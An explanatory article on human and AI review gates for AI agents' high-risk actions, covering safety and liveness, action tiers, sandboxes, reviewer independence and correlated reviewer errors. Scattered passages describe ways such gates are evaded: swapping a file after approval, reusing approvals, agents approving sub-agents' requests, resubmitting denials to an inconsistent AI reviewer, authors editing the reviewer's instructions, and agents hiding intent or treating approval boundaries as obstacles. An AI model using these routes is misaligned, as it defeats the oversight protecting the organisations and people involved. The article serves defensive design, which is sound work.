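# Human and Independent Review of High-Risk AI Actions: Fallback Reviewers, Delay and Safety

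## What a review gate is and what it trades

A review gate is a point at which a computer system holds a proposed action until a reviewer approves or denies it. The idea is older than computing, but it is now also applied to AI agents, which are systems, usually built on language models, that run commands, change files and make payments on a person's behalf. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) observes that people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before they act on it, whereas an agent that errs has already acted.

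The author of a request is the agent or the person directing it. The reviewer may be a person or a separate AI system. There should also be a human owner, the named person accountable for the agent or for the system it acts on. An organisation installs a gate to guarantee that no high-risk action runs without independent approval. It also wants its work done, and the two aims conflict whenever a reviewer fails to answer.

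### One request, from proposal to record

Suppose an agent that handles supplier invoices is about to pay €48,000 to a firm whose bank details changed last week. Instead of sending the money, it submits a proposal listing the operation, recipient, account number, amount and reason. This structured record is easier to judge than free text because the gate does not have to work out what a line of code would do.

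The gate checks the proposal against its policy, which requires review of large payments to a changed account, and holds it. The hold works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this principle complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Telling the agent to ask first is no substitute for that check. When Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, they still permitted most of the dangerous operations.

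Next, the gate notifies a reviewer, here the finance manager, who looks at the invoice and may call the supplier. The manager approves, denies, or does not respond.

If the manager approves, a separate component that holds the bank credentials makes the payment. This step needs its own check because the request can change between approval and execution. An early version of Jing's system compared only the description of an action with what the gate had approved, so a tester could get approval for one file, swap in another and run it. The tester could also reuse an old approval. To fix these flaws, Jing made each approval valid once, and only for the exact bytes that will run. Likewise, approval of the €48,000 payment should not cover a second payment, or the same payment to another account.

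Finally, the system records the proposal, the decision, the reviewer's identity and the result, and an auditor reads the record later. Jing divides the work the same way, among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, although that gate applies fixed rules without consulting a person. The study is a single-author preprint that uses the author's own benchmark, so the flaws it found are probably more useful to a designer than its success rates.

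### Approval before, supervision during, audit after

A review gate requires approval before an action is taken. Organisations also supervise actions while they run and audit them afterwards. "Oversight" often refers to all three, but the difference between them matters most when the human reviewer is absent.

An action that needs prior approval doesn't run if the reviewer doesn't respond, whereas a supervised action runs unless someone stops it. An engineer watching a two-hour data migration can stop it to limit the damage, but if the engineer walks away, the migration continues. Some actions, such as a payment or a deletion, may also finish in less than a second, which is too fast for anyone to supervise.

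Auditing actions afterward causes no delay, and it may be enough for reversible actions. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a version of it called "compromise recording". If an army knows that an enemy has read its tactical plan, it can draw up a new one, so a reliable record of the loss can partly substitute for preventing it. They were doubtful about relying on this in computers, where a clever attacker can erase the traces. If an agent deletes data that nobody copied, an audit also cannot bring it back. An audit can, however, find approvals that a gate's reviewer should not have given.

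### Where the principles come from

Separation of duties is the rule that no one may both propose and approve the same sensitive action. It comes from accounting. DNV's *Separation of duties and IT security* gives the standard examples. The employee who receives cheques should not also approve write-offs, and the employee who deposits cash should not also reconcile the bank statements, because someone with both jobs in either pair could steal and then hide the theft in the books. Zurko and Simon (2011), in *Separation of Duties*, use the example of a purchase order and explain the rule's purpose as deterrence, since fraud is riskier to attempt when it needs two people. DNV describes separation of duties as the most difficult internal control to achieve and sometimes the costliest.

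It entered computer security theory largely through commerce. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, David Clark of M.I.T. and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in 1987 that security research had served the defence establishment's interest in secrecy and neglected businesses' need for correct records. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

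Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a closely related principle, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people can keep the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command, an arrangement generally called the two-person rule.

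The same paper describes something much like a modern review gate. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that a protected file carry a "prescript", a rule that allows for human judgement before access. When someone authorised to change a file's access list tried to do so, the prescript might delay the change for a day, or until a second person attempted the same change, or until a designated person sent a signal. They also saw the availability problem, noting that if a key member of a finance department falls ill, the manager may have no way to let a colleague open the budget file.

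### Safety and liveness

A review gate is supposed to deliver what computer scientists call safety and liveness. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a safety property as a claim that something will not happen in a program, and a liveness property as a claim that something must happen. For example, a safety property might be that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually stops.

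In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider make the distinction precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Here, σ is an execution and σᵢ is its first i states.

- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation β is still outside *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that α followed by β is in *P*.

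A breach of safety happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired afterwards, while a liveness property always leaves room for the good event to happen later. Their examples of liveness include guaranteed service, where every request is eventually served. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specification that seems to contain a single requirement may contain both. For example, "The payment waits until the manager decides" requires that no payment happen before the decision and that the decision eventually come.

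The safety property of a review gate is that no high-risk action runs without valid independent approval. If the €48,000 leaves the account at 14:02 and the manager approves the payment at 14:10, the later approval does not undo the breach, even if it appears in the log. The property does not require the reviewer to think about the action before approving it, and users of some AI agents approve nearly every prompt they see.

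The liveness property is that every request eventually gets a decision and legitimate work proceeds. This formal definition is too weak for an office. A request that has waited six days does not breach it, because the manager might answer on the seventh. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, remark that in most real systems a sufficiently late response is as bad as none. Designers therefore replace "eventually" with a deadline. On Alpern and Schneider's definitions, "every request gets a decision within an hour" is a safety property, because any breach happens at an identifiable time. This makes the deadline much easier to monitor.

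A gate can also meet one half of the liveness property, that every request gets a decision, without meeting the other, that legitimate actions run. For example, if a gate denies any request still unanswered after an hour and all the reviewers have gone home, every request gets a decision on time but no held action runs. A report that counts only decided requests would miss this failure, so the two halves must be checked separately. Wrong denials can block legitimate actions even when every component is working. Jing's system, for example, refused 11.1% of benign tasks.

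### Why no rule guarantees both

No rule can guarantee both safety and liveness if a reviewer may never answer. Suppose a legitimate high-risk request gets no answer. If the system eventually runs the action anyway, it does so without approval, which violates safety. If it never runs the action, legitimate work stays undone, which violates liveness.

| Rule when nobody answers | No high-risk action runs unapproved | Every request gets a decision | Legitimate work proceeds despite silence |
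|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | Yes | No | No |
| Deny after an hour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run after an hour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a second reviewer, then deny | Yes | Yes | Only if the second reviewer answers |

A designer who accepts some unapproved actions may not be able to confine them to cases where the reviewer is truly unavailable. Gilbert and Lynch prove a similar limit for computer networks. In their proof, several servers hold copies of one value, and the network loses every message between server p₁ and the rest. When a client asks server p₂ for the value, p₂ is in the same state whether p₁ has accepted v₁ or v₂, however long p₂ waits. It must therefore either return an answer that may be wrong or never return one. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the same error can occur even when no message is lost, because p₂ cannot distinguish a long delay from a loss.

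Similarly, while the manager reviewing a payment hasn't responded, the gate's state is the same whether they would approve it or deny it. It is also the same whether they are in hospital or on the phone with the supplier, finding out that the new account is fraudulent. A rule that runs the action after an hour will therefore sometimes run it just before a denial arrives.

A better-known impossibility result fits the gate less well. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no fully asynchronous protocol for agreeing on a yes or a no can be certain of reaching a decision if even one process may stop without warning. Part of the difficulty is again that the other processes cannot distinguish a stopped process from a very slow one. But their proof excludes clocks, and hence time-outs, whereas a gate has a clock. A time-out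 allows the gate to reach a decision, though without the reviewer's judgement. Fischer and colleagues also had to rule out the trivial protocol that always returns the same answer, which corresponds to a gate that denies everything.

They added that such problems may still be solvable in practice under more realistic assumptions about timing. The same is true of a review gate. If an on-call reviewer answers every request within fifteen minutes, no request goes unanswered and the dilemma does not arise. The guarantee then depends on maintaining that staffing.

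Adding reviewers reduces the number of unanswered requests. Suppose a gate holds 200 requests a day and each reviewer independently misses 5% of them. One reviewer would leave ten requests a day unanswered. If any one reviewer can approve a request, two reviewers would leave an average of one unanswered every two days, and three would leave one every forty days. The number never reaches zero, and in practice the misses would probably not be fully independent, because reviewers share public holidays, chat systems and electricity supplies. A single event can also multiply requests while slowing the answers, as happened when Waymo's driverless cars stalled during a San Francisco blackout.

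An AI reviewer that answers in seconds at any hour reduces delay more than a third colleague would, but the tradeoff between delay and safety remains. Actions can still stall if the service goes down or passes a hard case to a person who is asleep, and fast answers are of little use if the reviewer approves actions it should have denied.

### Failing closed and failing open

Since the guarantees cannot both hold, someone has to choose which one to give up. A gate fails closed if it blocks the action when review is unavailable, and fails open if it lets the action run. The choice also applies when the gate itself breaks down. Jing's benchmark, for instance, includes 32 cases with deliberate faults, such as a corrupted policy file or an unwritable log, to test whether the system fails closed.

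The classic argument for closing is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they attribute to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The principle is that access should be denied unless it is explicitly permitted. They reason that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, and the person refused soon complains. A faulty mechanism for finding reasons to refuse tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same asymmetry applies to review gates. A supplier who has not received €48,000 will call, but an unreviewed deletion may go unnoticed for months.

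This is a good argument for a default, but it does not settle every case. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Blocking an action is harmless only when inaction is harmless. If an agent proposes to revoke a stolen password at three in the morning, waiting for approval makes the problem worse. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets insiders out in an emergency.

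Gilbert and Lynch report that when networks are unreliable, builders of large systems set different requirements for different operations. A query may return slightly stale data, while a purchase must be correct or wait. They also describe an airline reservation system that can use out-of-date information while most seats are free but needs more accurate data as the plane fills. Such a system as a whole guarantees neither correctness nor availability, but each part can have the guarantee it needs. A review gate can be divided in the same way, so that an agent searches freely but its payments wait for a person's review.

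## Deciding which actions must wait for review

To divide a gate this way, someone has to decide in advance which of an agent's actions will wait. They can list the actions the agent can take, rate each by the harm it could do, and assign it to one of four tiers: run freely, run with notice, wait for approval, or never run. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud business, warns that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets a dangerous decision through without review.

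### Listing and rating the actions

An agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow, so the list of its possible actions starts with those. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes tools that work only in a confined space from those that reach internal or outside systems, and reading from writing. Database access therefore needs at least two entries, one for reading and one for writing. A computer-use agent clicks and types in a browser and can do whatever a person at the same screen could, so this method does not work for it. The designer has to list effects instead, such as sending money or publishing a page, and restrict them through the permissions on the agent's accounts.

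The organisation then rates each action on whether it can be undone, how much harm it could do, and whether it affects anyone outside the organisation. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where a mistaken booking is easy to move, with an agent that emails outsiders. A database change may be easy to reverse, but its effects are harder to undo once it has triggered a contract or a sale. Effects outside the organisation deserve a separate rating because a company that can restore its own files still can't take back a message an outsider has read.

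These ratings describe the impact of a mistake. IMDA treats risk as a function of both impact and likelihood. A mistake is more likely, for example, when the task is complex, when the AI can choose the steps, or when it is exposed to web pages that may contain an attacker's instructions.

For the agent that handles supplier invoices, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Reaches outside? | Tier |
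|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Very small | No | Run freely |
| Correct an invoice's expense category | Yes, in minutes | Small | No | Run with notice |
| Pay €48,000 to a changed account | Rarely | The whole amount | Yes | Wait for approval |
| Raise its own payment limit | Yes, but perhaps too late | Very large | Yes | Never run |

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation company, scored each type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Another 30%, such as repairs to a broken connection between two systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and permission changes.

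Granting an access request often means changing permissions, so Dayos's scheme depends on how precisely it defines those two categories. Huang and Zhou (2026) explain in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that the gate blocks safe actions if categories are too coarse, and that categories become a burden to maintain if they are too fine.

### Assigning the tiers

AWS's guidance uses three of the four tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead with the operator's knowledge. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, before the agent can act.

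*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of notice in which the user has a brief window, for example 30 seconds, to cancel an action. Unlike approval, notice lets the action run if the user doesn't respond, so this tier suits only actions that the organisation could tolerate with no review at all.

AWS has no tier for actions that an agent should never take. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that guidance from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) does call for such "do-not-do" rules, along with human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. When an action is forbidden to the agent, reviewers don't get a request that they might wrongly approve, and a person can still take the action with their own credentials.

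The gate should apply its deny rules first. Huang and Zhou's design does this, then applies the allow rules and sends whatever remains to a person, so unlisted actions wait for review. IMDA is stricter and recommends denying new actions that have no approval policy. Sending them to a person lets more work continue, but that person must then judge the request without written guidance. Denial seems the better default for an agent with powerful tools, and the designer can use the log of denied actions to find gaps in the rules.

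The right tier also depends on where the action happens. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that manage servers, lets an agent change settings freely in development, with notice in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system), and only with approval in production. The agent needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and it can't delete anything in production.

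Even the exact text of a command may not be enough to determine its tier. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe an AI reviewer built for the code editor Cursor. A command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents, so the reviewer can open the file before it decides. IMDA similarly recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, even when the type of action is routine. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

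Tiers can change as evidence accumulates. The amount of human control should match an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and an organisation can relax it once an agent has proved reliable. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks when failures are rare. If an action goes wrong once in 1,000 times, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a failure. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. An agent that takes the action five times a day would need more than two years of working days to complete that many.

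### How a sandbox reduces the number of requests

A sandbox is a confined workspace in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. A coding agent's sandbox might let it read files, edit one folder and run local commands, but not use the network. Only actions that would reach outside the sandbox then have to wait for review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, a separate AI agent reviews the request in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other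 three.

Most of the reduction in interruptions from 10,000 to 3 comes from the sandbox, which doesn't need anyone to judge individual actions. An organisation that insists on human approval for every crossing would keep that benefit, but its staff would have to answer 720 requests instead of 3.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox's settings. An approval rate of 99% could mean either that the boundary stops mostly harmless actions or that the reviewer is too lenient. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees, about four times the share in OpenAI's snapshot, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Cursor's reviewer isn't necessarily stricter, because the two products send different actions to review.

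When too many mundane actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends fixing the boundary that determines which actions need review before trying to make the reviewer more permissive. An administrator might add a scratch folder that the agent often uses, or allow the exact command that runs a project's tests. A rule that allowed every command beginning with "python" would be far too broad, because the agent could then run almost any program it wrote. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's similar policy for network access, which lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks known unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

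According to the documentation, the reviewer "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary." If Codex deletes an afternoon's unsaved work inside its permitted folder, no request reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model strategically hiding its intent might do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks benign.

Drawing a sandbox's boundary therefore puts every action inside it in the tier that runs without waiting for review, and those actions need a rating like any others. A folder is a good candidate for a sandbox if it contains copies that the owner can restore, but not if it holds the only copy of the customer records, even if the agent has no network access.

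### Approving a plan or approving each step

Designers must also choose how much a reviewer approves at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems and reports that production systems mostly use approval of single commands or tool calls. The advantage is that each approval covers a precise action. Jing's system and the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* both tie each approval to one exact call, and in the latter the approval also expires.

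The weakness of judging each action separately is that the information needed may lie outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes. Suppose the invoice agent needs approval for payments above €10,000, and a fraudulent supplier sends five invoices for €9,600 each. The agent pays all five without review. Even a reviewer who saw every payment might approve each one, because each matches an invoice.

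Reviewers can see the purpose of an agent's actions more clearly when they approve a whole plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent presents its intended steps, and the user can edit and approve them all before anything happens and still intervene later. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, but it gives no figures.

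Step-by-step approval also gets harder as tasks grow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its customers' agents, found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests the difference is partly because complex tasks have more steps and experienced users give their agents more independence.

However, a plan describes only what the agent expects to do. The invoice agent may propose to "pay this week's invoices" before it has opened the email with the new bank details. If the manager approves the plan and the payment then runs without further review, nobody has approved the account that receives the money. The manager can't fix this by editing the plan, because the new bank details aren't in it yet.

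The two forms of approval work better together. A reviewer can approve a plan's purpose and limits, and the gate can hold each high-risk step until its details are known. AWS recommends including the agent's execution history in a review request, which would let the manager see the four earlier payments when judging the fifth. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets budgets for spending and for the number of changes within a period. A daily limit per supplier would have stopped the five payments even though each was below the threshold.

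Some harmful sequences will still get past plans and limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had added monitoring of whole sequences of actions after a long-running model failed in new ways during internal use.

### When a review pays for itself

The tiers rest on judgements about harm, and a short calculation can check whether a review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. Let *R* be the cost of the reviewer's time and *D* the cost of the delay. A review pays when

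*p* × *L* × *c* > *R* + *D*.

Suppose a review takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, so *R* is $5. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000, its expected loss is $50. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate saves $25 on average, which leaves $20 to cover any delay. If the catch rate is only 13.6%, a figure from research on reviewer performance, the review saves $6.80 and leaves $1.80. Below 10%, the review costs more than it saves even if it causes no delay.

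Wrong denials add to the cost of review. If the reviewer refuses 2% of legitimate requests, and each refusal costs $100 in lost or repeated work, that adds about $2 per request. At a catch rate of 13.6%, this is enough to make the review a net loss.

*L* is smaller when an action can be reversed. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, the loss is the cost of restoring it. If that cost is $200, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance, the expected loss is 20 cents, which is less than a five-minute review would cost. Keeping deleted files for 30 days may therefore do more good than reviewing each deletion, without causing any delay.

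A cheaper reviewer also makes it worthwhile to review more actions. If an AI review cost five cents and caught half of the dangerous actions, it would be worth using on any action with an expected loss above ten cents, ignoring the cost of delay. This favours screening many actions automatically and having people review few. AWS likewise recommends an automated first pass that removes clear policy violations, so that people see only the ambiguous cases.

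An organisation can also use the calculation to identify actions that the agent should never take. With a 50% catch rate, $25 of the original $50 expected loss remains after review, and the review costs $5. If the agent's work is worth less than $30 to the organisation, the agent should not take the action even with approval. With a 13.6% catch rate, that threshold rises to $48.20. The comparison should also include having a person do the work, which may cost more but carry less risk.

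The rule depends on *p*, which designers can rarely estimate well, partly because people disagree about which actions are risky. If the true chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $5, and a review with a 50% catch rate saves $2.50, only half of what it costs. The rule is therefore most useful for clear cases, such as an action that isn't worth reviewing on any plausible estimate of *p*. Averages can also mislead when a single loss would be ruinous. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million should not treat that loss as equivalent to a hundred losses of $50,000.

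### From tiers to a daily workload

The tiers determine how much work reviewers receive. If a company's agents propose 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day and its gate holds 4% of them, reviewers get 80 requests, or ten an hour.

The 4% is an assumption, but it falls between two published figures. Anthropic found that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, which would mean 16 requests a day if the company held only those. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions crossed the sandbox boundary, which would mean 144 a day. Neither figure directly measures how much an organisation should hold. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. Anthropic's figure also leaves out reversible actions, which can still be harmful enough to review. OpenAI's figure depends on where OpenAI drew the boundary.

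At five minutes each, the 80 reviews cost $400 a day, not counting the time requests wait in a queue. With a 50% catch rate, the reviews pay for themselves if the held actions would otherwise cause more than $800 a day in expected losses.

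## Choosing a reviewer who is independent of the agent

The value of those 80 reviews depends on who does them. A reviewer who would make the same mistake as the agent will approve it, however carefully they read the request. "Independent" is too vague for anyone to audit, but it breaks down into five conditions that someone can check:

- The reviewer did not propose the action.
- The author did not choose the reviewer.
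- The reviewer sees evidence that the author did not write.
- Nobody rewards the reviewer for getting the task finished.
- The reviewer does not share the author's blind spots.

### How to check the conditions

The account that submits a request may not be its only author. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. If a clerk asks an agent to settle the week's invoices and the agent starts a sub-agent to make a payment, the clerk and both agents count as authors of the payment request. A gate that compares only account names would let the main agent approve its sub-agent's request. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people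 can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other." To prevent this, the gate needs a record of who started each task and every agent below them, and should refuse approval from any of them.

The gate should also pick the reviewer, from a list that the author can't edit. Letting the author resubmit a denied request has much the same effect as letting the author choose the reviewer, because AI reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. When Jing asked three language models to judge the same cases five times each, with the randomness setting at zero, the five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous request 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, an agent that submits the request three times has a 49% chance of getting it through. Trębacz and colleagues describe how Codex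 limits this by stopping the agent's run after repeated denials.

Evidence is harder to separate from the agent that presents it. If the invoice agent writes, "Supplier confirmed new bank details by email", the reviewer might open the email to check. But if a fraudster sent it, the reviewer would read the same false account that misled the agent. Surapani and colleagues use an email inbox as their example of a tool that gives an agent both information and hostile instructions. The reviewer would do better to call the phone number in the supplier's original contract.

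Whoever writes a code change may even control the instructions its reviewer follows. In July 2026, GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, had its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, take custom instructions from the base branch, which is the existing version of the code. By September, GitHub had switched to the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, including any the author makes to the reviewer's instructions. GitHub made the switch so that developers could test new instructions without merging them first.

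This matters more now that Copilot can approve pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) as well as comment on them. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. They would be wise to exclude the instruction files from those Copilot can approve.

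Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They therefore give the review to a separate agent. An organisation can check whether human reviewers' targets create similar pressure. A finance manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers within 30 days has a reason to approve a doubtful payment on day 29. Reviewers who are blamed only for bad approvals have the opposite incentive, because denying everything is safest for them.

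The way to find out whether two reviewers have the same blind spots is to give both the same test requests and count how often they miss the same ones. This can't be established from an organisation chart.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Did not propose the action | Not chosen by the author | Has other evidence | No reward for finishing | Different blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task | No | No | Sometimes | No | Partly |
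| A colleague | Yes | If the gate assigns them | If they look for it | Usually | Probably |
| The human owner | Usually | Yes | If they look for it | Often not | Partly |
| A second instance of the same model | If it starts afresh | If the gate starts it | If the gate supplies it | If it only reviews | No |
| A different model | Yes | If the gate selects it | If the gate supplies it | If it only reviews | Partly |

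Codex's default mode sends approval requests to the user who gave the task. That user knows what they meant, so they are well placed to notice when the agent has misunderstood them. But they can't independently check their own mistakes, and a dishonest user could have the agent propose a theft and then approve it.

GitHub currently treats the user as an author of a Copilot pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, the user's own approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. Earlier wording from GitHub makes clear that the user here is the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the restriction is meant to ensure an independent review before merging. The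 rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can now automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. An organisation that also lets Copilot approve pull requests should test whether Copilot's approval counts on changes it wrote itself. If it does, and the repository requires only one approval, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and merge it without another person reviewing it.

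A colleague is the best general choice. They didn't propose the action and usually gain nothing if it goes ahead. Their mistakes are also likely to differ from the agent's. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises a study in which the errors of AI-written checking programs clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors varied widely. The main drawback is that a colleague may know little about the task and have to rely on the agent's explanation of it. Two colleagues who regularly review each other's requests may also start approving them as a courtesy.

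The human owner usually knows the system better and has to answer for any loss. However, an owner who promised their director that the agent would save £200,000 a year has a reason to keep it busy. They may also have written the agent's instructions, in which case they probably haven't thought of whatever the instructions leave out. An owner makes a better reviewer if somebody else gave the agent its task and the owner's targets include losses as well as savings.

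A second instance of the same model is the cheapest option. It can meet four of the conditions if the gate sets it up properly, which includes withholding the agent's conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes a reviewer that continues the same conversation from one that starts with a fresh context. A reviewer with a fresh context can't see the agent's reasoning, but it still has the same training. Using a different model may address this, because its training is at least partly different, but how well it works depends on how often the two models fail together.

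### What shared errors cost

Suppose two reviewers must both approve an action, so that one denial is enough to block it. Each misses a share *m* of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is *m* × *m*. To allow for shared errors, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). If the scores have a correlation of *r*, their covariance is *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), and the share that both miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

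P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2, the pair misses 4% of dangerous actions when *r* = 0 and 12% when *r* = 0.5. The second reviewer catches a fraction (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) of the first reviewer's misses, which follows from dividing the formula by *m* and subtracting the result from 1.

This affects whether a second review is worth paying for. If an action has an expected loss of $50 and each review costs $5, one reviewer with a 20% miss rate leaves an expected loss of $10. The table shows how much of that $10 a second reviewer saves.

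| Correlation of misses, *r* | Both miss | Second reviewer catches, of the first's misses | Saving per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | $8.00 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | $6.00 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | $4.00 |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% | $1.60 |

The second review pays for itself only if *r* is below 0.375, even before counting any delay.

A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be the better choice if they are more independent. If the reviewers miss different shares of dangerous actions, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss is *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]. If the reviewer who misses 20% is paired with one who misses 40%, and their misses correlate at 0.1, about 10% of dangerous actions get past both, compared with 12% for two reviewers who each miss 20% and whose misses correlate at 0.5.

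### How similar language models' errors are

Language models share many errors, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models that answered a different set of 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

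On that larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Even after accounting for these links, pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. A different brand name is weak evidence that two models are independent. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

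These percentages can't stand in for *r* in the formula, because they show how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong at the same time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring *r*. It compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research.

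If two AI reviewers each missed 20% of dangerous actions and their misses had that study's average correlation of 0.77, about 16% of dangerous actions would get past both, so adding the second reviewer would catch only about another 4% of them. With a correlation in the human range of 0.1 to 0.3, 6% to 9% would get past both.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why asking the same model again is of limited use. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and split each error into a part that recurs every time the model answers the same question and a part that varies randomly between attempts. Averaging repeated attempts reduces the random part but not the recurring part. The recurring errors of different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.6 to 0.7 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Unlike Kim and colleagues,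 this study found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

A model's reviews are partly random, so a second attempt can find something new. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of defects both found divided by the number either found. For reviews by the same model, the overlap was 52.2%, so almost half of the defects appeared in only one review. Even so, *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware code, recommends combining different models rather than running the same one again.

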